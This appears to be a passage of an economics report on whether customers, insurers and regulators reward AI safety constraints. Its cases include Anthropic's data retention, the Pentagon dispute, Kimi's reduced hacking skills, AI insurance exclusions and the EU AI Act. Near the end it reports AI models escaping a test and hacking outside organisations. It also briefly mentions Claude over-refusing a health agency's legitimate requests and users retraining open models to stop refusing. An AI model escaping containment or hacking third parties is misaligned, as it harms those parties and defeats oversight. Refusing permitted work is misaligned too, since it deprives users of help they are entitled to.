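Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety research and building models that appeal to companies, because "businesses value trust and reliability". This is plausible for constraints that protect the buyer, such as resistance to commands hidden in a web page. It makes little difference to a customer whether the supplier calls such traits safety or quality.

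The independent evidence doesn't show how much these traits matter to buyers. Axios noted in July that customers kept paying premium prices despite complaints about cost and restrictions, but also that Anthropic's models topped most independent benchmarks. Customers may have valued the restrictions or put up with them to get the best model. Axios's use of "despite" suggests that it thought the second more likely.

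Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites the firm's survey of 820 people who make decisions about AI for their organisations. The leading measures of success were higher productivity (55 percent) and lower costs (51 percent). The survey asked how organisations judge their AI projects, not why they choose a supplier. A bank might judge a project by the hours it saves and still refuse any supplier that could not keep its data confidential. Safety can be an entry requirement in this way, in which case the contract goes to the most capable or cheapest supplier that meets it.

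Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 suggest that customers reward capability. Revenue grew by 45 percent over the previous quarter to 16.8 billion dollars, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing by the company's own standards. He attributes the slowdown mainly to users' dislike of several versions of Claude Opus and to OpenAI's impressive new model, Astra. Anthropic did not become noticeably less careful that summer, so if Mowshowitz is right, its reputation for safety was not enough to make up for a weaker product. But he also mentions trouble over data retention, where a safeguard itself was driving customers away.

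### Banks that wanted privacy and monitoring

Until June 2026, many banks, hospitals and law firms used Claude under an arrangement called zero data retention, in which automated systems checked each exchange for misuse and then discarded it. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began keeping all traffic on those two models for 30 days.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why. The most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so a system that checks one exchange at a time will miss it. Anthropic had also seen people steal companies' login details and use their accounts, which is hard to detect without a record of normal use.

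Customers told Anthropic that they understood the purpose, but many could not accept the method. A bank that lets another company store sensitive data may have to notify its own customers and amend its contracts. Strict rules also govern who may see privileged legal papers or drug safety reports, and a reviewer at Anthropic would not qualify.

In September, after consulting more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks, Anthropic announced a new design called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The records stay in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen logins or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Any warning goes to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the data.

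Anthropic doesn't charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but customers pay their cloud provider to store the logs. Customers also take over following up on warnings, so their security managers now have to staff the alert queue, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

The redesign cut *l*, which in the first section's formula is the profit lost with customers who dislike a constraint, while keeping most of the constraint. One customer said it could now use AI in regulated parts of its business where it couldn't before. A safeguard that opens up new business comes close to what Amodei means by synergy. But Anthropic chose which customers to quote, and most of them praised their control over their own data, while few said much about detecting misuse.

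The new design also changes whom the monitoring protects. A bank has strong reasons to act on a warning that a thief is using its account, and it would normally want to know if an employee was trying to build a cyberweapon. But if a customer profited from the misuse, the warning would go to an organisation that wanted to ignore it, much as factories in Gujarat chose who inspected their pollution. Large banks are unlikely to ignore such warnings, and they have their own regulators. The risk would grow if Anthropic extended the same terms to firms with less to lose.

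Competition influenced the outcome. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic acted after OpenAI had adopted zero data retention. The new safeguards were not ready in September, so Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable in the meantime. For those customers, it temporarily stopped keeping the records it had called necessary for catching the most sophisticated misuse. Buyers eventually got a better-designed safeguard, but they had a weaker one until it was ready.

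### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, began with a contract that both sides had wanted. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives a largely undisputed history. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to 200 million dollars.

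Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its ordinary ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions and could not see how the Pentagon was using the model. Officials raised no security concerns about the terms at first, and granted the company a top-secret clearance while the terms were in force.

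Claude's restrictions had already caused trouble for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of its requests, presumably because questions about dangerous diseases resemble those of someone planning an attack. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Judge Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result.

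In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a clause permitting any lawful use. The order would rule out any supplier that insisted on such a constraint, however good its product.

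Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created with saboteurs and hostile foreign powers in mind, or perhaps use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused, at great risk to the company, in the same month that Anthropic dropped the central pledge of its scaling policy.

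On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from doing business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Within days, agencies including the Treasury and the State Department were removing Claude.

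The government's actions don't fit the claim that it considered Anthropic dangerous. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, the Pentagon's negotiator emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here". In April, after Anthropic announced its new model, Mythos, government officials were discussing how to work with the company on it. A seller has some protection from a buyer's attempts to punish it if the buyer badly wants its product.

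Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled that one designation was unlawful. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had no real grounds to believe the company would sabotage its own model. She also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

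A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress never gave the government power to blacklist a supplier for openly stating limits on its product and holding to them.

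The judges disagreed, in effect, about what makes a supplier trustworthy. The majority saw a supplier that might say no in wartime as unreliable, while Henderson saw one that says in advance what it won't do as honest. Customers can hold either view, and the one that prevails determines whether stating limits openly helps or hurts a supplier.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018.

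The contract itself was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. It was worth at most 100 million dollars a year, or 25 million a quarter, which is about 0.15 percent of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The ban on dealing with military contractors threatened far more, because it meant the government could try to take away Anthropic's other customers, which most buyers can't do. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, although it had reason to choose a high figure because it was asking for emergency relief.

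CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what might count as a supply chain risk. Another company that shares Anthropic's objections might now keep quiet about them or stay out of military work. If it keeps quiet and signs a military contract, the industry loses a constraint that might have spread.

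### The people who switched apps

Many consumers took the opposite side. After OpenAI announced its deal, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent in a day, and Claude reached first place in Apple's app store.

This is an unusual case of demand for a constraint that protects other people from the buyer. In most markets, the people a buyer might harm have no influence over the seller, but here they could be customers of the same company. Americans who worry about government surveillance can buy Claude subscriptions, so Anthropic could lose a customer who wanted fewer limits and gain customers among the people those limits protect. Makers of specialised military equipment do not have the public as a second market.

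The size of the gain is hard to judge from the 295 percent rise in deletions. If one user in 2,000 deleted the app on an ordinary day, that rise would bring the rate to about one in 500. People who delete the app may still use the website or pay for a subscription. An app store ranking reflects a burst of new downloads, and many people who download a free app never pay for it.

If a subscription brings in 20 dollars a month, Anthropic would need about 417,000 extra subscribers for a full year to replace the maximum value of the Pentagon contract. If they left after three months, it would need nearly 1.7 million. A popular consumer product could gain that many, but replacing the business of every military contractor would be much harder.

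It is unclear whether the gain lasted. In Zou's survey of American users of AI assistants about three months later, far more people relied mainly on ChatGPT than on Claude. Zou did not run the same survey before the dispute, so Claude's share may have grown a lot and still been small. The survey rules out a mass migration to Claude that lasted until June. Claude was also the most trusted assistant in the survey, which is consistent with the dispute having improved many people's opinion of Anthropic without changing which assistant they used every day.

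### A model with fewer hacking skills

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, provides a rare measurement of how much a safety constraint reduced a model's capability. To limit misuse, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, compared with 33 percent for the previous model. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement on this test, and still released a model far better at hacking than its predecessor.

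Moonshot published the model's weights in November, so anyone can download and modify it. A developer that offers its model only through its own service can monitor users and block requests, but it has no such control once the weights are public. The choice of method is sensible because users can often train a downloaded model to stop refusing, whereas they would have to supply missing knowledge themselves.

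The people who gain from the constraint are mostly potential victims of cyberattacks, who don't choose the model. Some buyers lose by it, because security teams use hacking skills to find weaknesses in their own systems. Most customers want help with other kinds of work and would hardly notice it. On this reasoning, both *s·g* and *l* should be small, and the constraint should have little effect on sales.

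The known response fits that expectation but doesn't test it. In early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on a general index run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, so the constraint evidently did not stop Moonshot from building a competitive model. But the index measures what models can do, not whether anyone chose or avoided Kimi because of the missing material.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

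In all these cases, something else changed along with the constraint, or the customers had another reason to act as they did.

| Case | What happened | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's business sales | Companies kept paying premium prices | Its models topped most benchmarks |
| Thirty-day data retention | Regulated customers objected and growth slowed | Weaker Claude models, a strong rival, OpenAI's better privacy terms |
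| Pentagon contract | The government excluded Anthropic | Anger at public criticism, party politics, a wish to make an example |
| App switching | Users deleted ChatGPT and downloaded Claude | Free publicity, dislike of the government, existing complaints about OpenAI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | The model ranked first among open models | Improvements unrelated to the constraint |

The Pentagon case comes closest to isolating the effect of a constraint. Claude was the same product before and after the break, so its capability cannot explain the exclusion. But the department had accepted the two prohibitions for months, and Judge Lin concluded that it imposed the broader penalties because Anthropic had criticised it in public. A supplier that quietly held to the same terms might have lost only the contract.

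The app switching has a similar problem. OpenAI had angered some of its users that same month by removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and people who already wanted to leave may have used the Pentagon deal as a reason to go. Others may have just heard of Claude for the first time. A company can't count on a president to publicize its principles, so even a large effect here would be weak evidence of what less publicized constraints are worth.

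Anthropic may already have the data for a better test. The company said at the time that its retention rule of June 2026 applied only to organisations that had zero data retention and wanted to use the new models. Anthropic could compare how spending by these customers and by customers on ordinary terms developed before June, between June and September, and after it relaxed the rule. If spending grew by 30 percent over the summer among affected customers and by 45 percent among similar unaffected customers, the rule probably reduced growth by about 15 percentage points. Weaker models and a strong rival would have affected both groups, so their effects would largely cancel out.

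The groups would have to be similar, which is doubtful if one consists mostly of banks and hospitals, and the result would apply only to this one safeguard. A developer could learn what customers would pay for a constraint that protects outsiders by offering it to a random selection of business customers, at the same price and with the same model, and seeing how many renewed. Few developers would want to run that experiment, since it might show that customers don't care about the constraint.

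## Insurers: pricing safety or refusing the risk

An insurer can make a constraint profitable even when customers don't care about it. If a company's AI system injures a stranger and a court orders the company to pay, the company's liability insurer bears the loss. The insurer therefore wants fewer such injuries. It can charge careful clients less, demand precautions or refuse cover.

Suppose a company expects 200,000 dollars a year in claims over errors by its AI system. A safeguard, such as having staff approve risky actions, would cost 50,000 dollars a year and cut expected claims by 80,000, to 120,000. The safeguard is worth having because it saves more than it costs, but whether the company buys it depends on who gets the savings.

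| The company's position | What the safeguard saves it | Gain after paying for the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, pays every claim | 80,000 | +30,000 |
| Insured, same premium with or without the safeguard | 0 | −50,000 |
| Insured, premium falls by half of the saving | 40,000 | −10,000 |
| Insured, premium falls by three-quarters of the saving | 60,000 | +10,000 |

The insured company breaks even if the insurer passes on 62.5 percent of the saving. But the insurer has to inspect a safeguard before rewarding it, because otherwise every client would claim to have one. If an inspection costs the insurer 20,000 dollars a year, a discount between 50,000 and 60,000 dollars leaves both sides better off. If it costs more than 30,000 dollars, no discount can benefit both.

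The incentive also depends on victims being able to sue. If only half of the harm led to claims, the safeguard would save the insurer 40,000 dollars, and even if the insurer passed on all of that saving, it would not cover the cost of the safeguard. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a Californian policy group that insurance probably won't work without liability.

### Does insurance make firms safer?

Economists have traditionally worried about the opposite effect, moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone else will pay for the damage. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurers can reduce this problem and sometimes do better than government regulators. Insurers collect detailed information about risks and lose money if they misjudge them. An insurer that discovers a cheap precaution can require it and lower its premiums to win customers from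 its rivals.

A condensed version of their article, published by the Cato Institute, gives examples from older markets. Car insurers often took 20 percent off the premium for owners who installed a LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps recover stolen cars. They also pay for an institute that crash-tests new models. There is some direct evidence that workplaces became safer, especially at larger firms, when insurers based premiums on each employer's accident record.

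Ben-Shahar and Logue also compare two kinds of car insurance. Insurance for the driver's own injuries favours heavy vehicles, which protect the people inside. Liability insurance costs more for heavy vehicles because they do more damage to others. Similarly, a policy covering a company's own losses from AI gives the insurer a reason to protect the company, but the insurer has a reason to protect outsiders only if it also provides liability cover.

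*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses criticisms by the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who think such hopes are exaggerated. Their main objection is that insurers mostly limit a problem that insurance created. Without insurance, the company in the example above would have bought the safeguard anyway. Insurance at a fixed premium removed its reason to do so, and the discount merely restored it. Critics also point to insurers that charged too little to win business, or that encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information.

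Trout, who works for a company that certifies AI systems for insurance, replies that insurance can make firms safer than they would be without it when something else, such as overconfidence, makes them careless. If the founders of the company considering the safeguard believed that claims would be only 40 percent of their true level, they would expect it to save 32,000 dollars and wouldn't buy it. An insurer with better figures could persuade them to buy it by offering a discount of 60,000 dollars. Trout expects insurance to improve safety less where customers already punish failures, and most for catastrophes that harm outsiders.

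### What happened with cyber insurance

The closest precedent is cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches. It too began with little loss history and a risk that changed quickly, and policymakers hoped it would make companies more secure.

Most of the evidence suggests that cyberinsurers have done little to make companies prevent attacks. Research quoted in Boing Boing's *Why haven't cyberinsurers exerted more pressure on companies* (2019) found that insurers rarely required basic security procedures in their contracts, and that their discounts gave companies only a marginal incentive to invest in security. They did pay for outside experts to help after an attack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) still found that most policies encouraged companies to manage the consequences of a breach rather than prevent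 one. In a book based on interviews, observation and industry documents, Talesh concludes that insurers' risk-management services are largely symbolic.

Insurers appear to have improved security in at least one case. Tech Policy Press credits nervous insurers with helping to make it standard practice to use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. An insurer can check for this precaution cheaply, and could do the same for limits on what an AI agent can access or spend.

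Insurers also have a reason to overlook benefits to other insurers' clients. Suppose a precaution costs 50,000 dollars and prevents losses of 30,000 at the company that adopts it and 50,000 at other companies, because hackers can no longer reach them through its network. If that company's insurer has a tenth of the market, it saves 30,000 plus a tenth of 50,000, or 35,000 dollars, so it has no reason to fund the precaution. It would need 40 percent of the market to break even.

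*Competitive Cyber-Insurance and Internet Security* presents a formal model with a similarly pessimistic result. Even when insurers can observe and enforce each user's security at no cost, competition among them in most cases makes the network less secure than it would be without insurance. Users are still better off because the insurance pays for their losses. Insurers' ability to observe security, which the worked example relied on, is therefore not always enough for insurance to improve it.

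### AI cover in late 2026

For years, ordinary business policies covered many losses involving AI because nothing in them excluded it. Lawyers call this "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares it with the "silent cyber" cover that surprised insurers two decades ago. Insurers now worry, Lyons explains, that one badly adjusted AI inspection system could pass an entire run of defective products and produce thousands of identical claims.

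Such clustering makes a risk hard to insure even if its average cost is low. An insurer might have 1,000 clients, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing a million dollars through an AI error. If the errors are independent, the insurer pays about ten claims a year and almost never more than 25. If all the clients use one model that fails everywhere at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and a billion dollars in the other. Even a careful client can do little about a fault in a shared model, so the developer's precautions matter more to this insurer than the client's.

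In January 2026, insurers gained access to three standard AI exclusions for general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for injury and damage. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafted them. The insurer W.R. Berkley had already introduced a broader AI exclusion for other kinds of policy. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes all four.

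| Exclusion | What it removes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) arising out of generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | Only the personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in cover for products and completed work |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Liability for the use or development of AI, in policies for company directors, professional errors and fiduciaries |

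Insurers have widely sought permission to use these exclusions, but nobody has published a reliable count of the policies that contain them. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that an insurance marketplace found 4,078 state filing records of AI exclusions up to the end of July, of which 2,369 were in force. One insurer's exclusion can generate a record in every state, and a record in force means only that the insurer may use the exclusion. The filings therefore do not establish the claim in the headline *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). The same article reports that by April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and Berkley had filed to use the ISO forms or their own equivalents.

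The Big "I", an association of independent insurance agents, summarises an analysis by Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings, in *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. Seven insurers filed more than 60 percent of the AI exclusions in the first months of the year. Regulators had approved over 41 percent of these and refused less than 1 percent. The Big "I" calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer may apply only to its riskiest clients.

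*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, cites a news report that state commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of requests, a much higher rate. The lower figure may include requests still awaiting a decision, but either way, regulators have put up little resistance.

In September, most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers were moving towards explicit cover, while American ones focused on exclusions.

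People in the industry disagree about whether exclusions are wise. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that without the exclusions, insurers might refuse to cover a business at all. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects insurers to quickly add some form of exclusion to most kinds of policy. But she notes that a policy with a broad exclusion is harder to sell, and that some insurers may charge extra for AI risk instead.

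The large broker Marsh opposes blanket AI exclusions. Its chief executive, John Doyle, said in October that they could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", and that AI had led to very few claims so far (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers are paid to arrange cover, so Marsh has an interest in keeping AI insurable. But few claims also mean little data, which is one reason insurers give for excluding the risk.

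### What an exclusion does to demand

An insurer that pays no AI claims saves nothing when a client's AI becomes safer, so it has no reason to offer a discount. The broadest ISO exclusion can apply even if a contractor used AI for a single cost estimate that contributed to a later claim. Choosing a safer system or checking its work does not restore cover. CSIS describes this as regulating by withdrawal, because insurers refuse the risk without setting standards that a company could meet.

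Exclusions could still increase demand for safe AI by making buyers pay for AI failures. Suppose one AI system costs $50,000 a year more than another but reduces expected claims against its user by $80,000 a year. A company whose insurer covers both at the same premium will buy the cheaper system. If the insurer excludes AI, the company pays the claims itself and can expect to save $30,000 a year by choosing the safer system.

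This works only if the company knows it has lost its cover and can tell which system is safer. Interviewed by Hinton (2026) in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, Erin Kenneally says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Kenneally's company sells evidence for pricing AI risk, and the filings don't show how many companies have lost cover. But companies that haven't noticed an exclusion will keep buying AI as if they were insured.

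For an AI exclusion to encourage precautions, the company must also have enough to lose. Suppose a contractor with $200,000 in assets faces a 1 percent yearly chance of a million-dollar claim over an AI error. A precaution that costs $4,000 a year and halves that chance would prevent $5,000 of expected harm a year. But it would save the contractor only $1,000, because the contractor can't lose more than its $200,000. An insurer that covered the whole claim could take up to $5,000 off the premium in return for the precaution, which would make it worthwhile. Excluding AI therefore improves safety more among large buyers than small ones, and leaves the small ones' victims without full compensation.

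Buyers could also ask AI suppliers to promise to cover the losses. This promise costs less for a supplier that expects few failures than for a careless one, so it would work much like the warrants in simulated markets. Other buyers may stop using AI for risky work, in which case careful and careless suppliers would both lose sales.

### Cover tied to an audit

A few specialist policies reward safety more directly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, created a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. Under the plan described by Fortune (2025), independent auditors try to make an agent leak data, invent facts or act dangerously, and the price of insurance depends on how safe the system is. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, compares this with cheaper car insurance for vehicles with airbags.

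The voice-AI company ElevenLabs says it was the first to obtain an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, and the policy covers losses such as those caused when an agent gives a customer wrong information. The announcement doesn't disclose the premium, coverage limit or test scores. The case is evidence that certification can help a company get insurance, but not yet that safer agents cost less to insure.

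ElevenLabs also uses the certificate to sell its product. It tells business customers that agents built on its platform are up to 75 percent of the way to their own certification, and that one customer finished in four weeks. If businesses start to need certification to get insurance, they will have a reason to prefer suppliers that make certification easy. An insurer can then use its requirements for a developer's customers to influence the developer, even if it has never insured that developer.

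An insurer has a better reason to look for faults than an auditor whose client wants to pass, because the insurer pays if the audit missed something. That reason is weaker if one company certifies the system and another carries the risk. Kvist says "leading insurers" are offering the cover. If they abandon AIUC-1 or raise their prices after certified agents cause losses, that will count against the standard. With few claims so far, there is little evidence either way.

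AIUC's competitors include Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch. An Institute for Law & AI article, whose author also works for AIUC, lists them among the start-ups helping insurers price AI risk or offering dedicated cover. The market remains small. In August, Rosanes reported that no "admitted" product (one from an insurer licensed in the buyer's state) was available to replace the cover that the exclusions remove. By contrast, businesses could already buy separate cyber policies when insurers excluded cyber risks.

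Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, hope to repeat the success of Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance in Philadelphia, which they say rewarded safer buildings. Ordinary insurers may bring about a more modest change. Insuraviews expects them to split their AI exclusions into blanket ones and ones that exempt AI the client has disclosed and an auditor can examine. Such an exemption would give companies a financial reason to keep records and choose systems they can inspect.

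### Losses too large to insure

Insurance gives little protection against the worst outcomes, because a catastrophe could cost more than the developer and its insurers can pay. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover.

Suppose a developer with assets of 50 billion dollars runs a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a trillion dollars of damage. The expected harm is a billion dollars a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only 50 million. A safeguard that cost 100 million a year and halved the risk would prevent 500 million dollars of expected harm but save the developer only 25 million. If the developer bought 20 billion dollars of insurance and the insurer passed on its entire saving, the developer would save 35 million, which is still less than the safeguard's cost.

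An essay in Noema makes the same point about liability and proposes punitive damages, which exceed the harm a victim has suffered. After a smaller accident, a court could charge the developer an amount it can afford that also covers the disaster it risked. If such an accident had a one-in-ten chance of happening, damages of 10 billion dollars would match the billion dollars of expected harm in the example. This would not help if a disaster happened without a smaller accident first.

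Trout first thought the main problem was developers' inability to pay, but changed position after comparing their finances. In mid-2025, the largest technology companies could easily have survived a $20 billion bill, while several start-ups, possibly including Anthropic, could not. Anthropic's quarterly revenue has since grown to nearly $20 billion. Trout also doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave much differently if they had to hold $20 billion in reserve, and thinks the race for market share distorts their decisions more.

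Trout therefore recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophes, preferably from one specialised insurer that covers all the major developers. Such an insurer could demand the same expensive test from every developer, so none would fall behind by accepting it. It would also gain from safety research that helped several developers, which small competing insurers have little reason to fund. Trout would prefer a mutual, owned by its policyholders, and would ban cover from any insurer owned by a single developer.

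Nuclear power is the model. In the United States, each reactor operator must carry private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that policy pays, all the operators contribute to a common fund. An operator can lose money through a competitor's carelessness, so it has a reason to want strict inspections everywhere. The law also caps the industry's total liability, so the incentive stops growing once losses exceed the cap.

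AI developers who owned their insurer might instead agree to be lenient with one another, especially if none of them expected a disaster soon. Insurers would also have to price an event that has never happened. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests leaving that judgement to investors through catastrophe bonds, which regulators could make a condition of a developer's licence. Investors put up the money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but lose some or all of their money if a defined catastrophe occurs. If investors put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent for one developer and 2 percent for another, the riskier developer would pay about 10 million dollars more a year on a billion-dollar bond. The money would be available even if the developer went bankrupt, but safer developers would pay less only to the extent that investors could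 judge their safety.

No insurance can pay out after human extinction. Trout argues that precautions against insurable catastrophes should also reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that the two share causes. But Trout does not expect a suitable insurer to emerge unless governments require developers to buy coverage.

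## Regulators as gatekeepers: when rules favour the careful firm

Besides requiring insurance, governments can close a market to firms that don't comply with their rules, make every competitor pay for the same precaution, or fine the firms they catch breaking the rules. The careful firm in the first section has a constraint that costs 3 dollars per customer but brings in only 2, which leaves it a dollar behind a rival without the constraint. If the rival expects to pay 1.50 dollars per customer in fines, the careful firm is 50 cents ahead. If a rule makes the rival adopt the constraint, both firms bear the cost and neither is ahead. If the rival would rather leave the market than comply, the careful firm can win its customers.

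A requirement that binds every firm removes a careful firm's disadvantage without giving it an advantage. It can cost the careful firm money if customers had been paying extra for care that no competitor offered. But a firm that already has testers and procedures can usually comply sooner and more cheaply than one starting from nothing.

A firm that cares only about profit will comply if

$$C < qF + X$$

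where *C* is the cost of compliance, *q* is the chance of a penalty, *F* is its size and *X* is the profit the firm can expect to lose through exclusion from the market. Suppose compliance costs 50 million dollars a year and the fine is 1.5 billion. If the chance of paying it is 2 percent, the expected fine is only 30 million, so breaking the rule is more profitable. If the firm also earns 2 billion a year in that market and has a 2 percent chance of losing a year's access, it can expect to lose another 40 million, and compliance pays.

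### When companies need a rule

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that markets, liability law and regulation can all give a company selfish reasons to be careful. Markets do this only if customers can recognise a safe product, liability law only if victims can hold the developer responsible, and regulation only if regulators have enough information and expertise to write sensible rules and keep them up to date. Where these conditions fail, competition can lead companies to spend too little on safety even if they would all prefer that everyone was careful.

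Companies may still cooperate, and Askell and colleagues list five things that make it more likely. One is trust that the others will be careful too. The other four concern payoffs: a large gain if every company is careful, a large loss if none is, little harm to a company that is careful when others are not, and little profit for one that is careless when others are careful.

Suppose two developers each earn 10 if both are careful and 5 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it earns 2 and the careless one earns 9. A developer that thinks its rival will be careful with probability *t* expects to earn 2 + 8*t* by being careful and 5 + 4*t* by being careless, so it will be careful only if *t* is above 75 percent. An expected fine of 1 for carelessness lowers the threshold to 50 percent, and an expected fine of 3 makes being careful worthwhile if there is any chance that the rival will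 be careful. A small fine can therefore deter a developer that expects its rival to be careful, even if it would not deter one that expects its rival to be careless.

This changes if developers care only about their lead over rivals. A careless developer with a careful rival is then 7 ahead, so the expected fine must exceed 7 before being careful is the better choice. Askell and colleagues list an unwarranted focus on relative gains as one of the misconceptions that make cooperation harder.

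### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since August 2025. Providers must document their models, give information to the businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. A provider that documented a serious danger but ignored it would therefore break the law. But the Act doesn't say exactly how much risk is too much, so a lot depends on the regulator's judgement.

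The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or 15 million euros. The 1.5 billion dollar fine in the example above is 3 percent of a developer's turnover of 50 billion dollars.

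The chance of a penalty is harder to estimate. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, counted 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in eight years, or about 47 a year. If a thorough evaluation took six people three months, the unit's entire staff, doing no other work, could complete 24 a year.

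In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission has since opened complaint channels for the public, businesses that build on AI models, and whistleblowers, which should help it detect a larger share of violations without many more inspectors.

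The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler (2026), in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says that supervision had been very cooperative until then, and that the office now expects the paperwork to be ready. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that by October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, although it was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. If it doesn't, a developer could be careless with its most capable models until their release.

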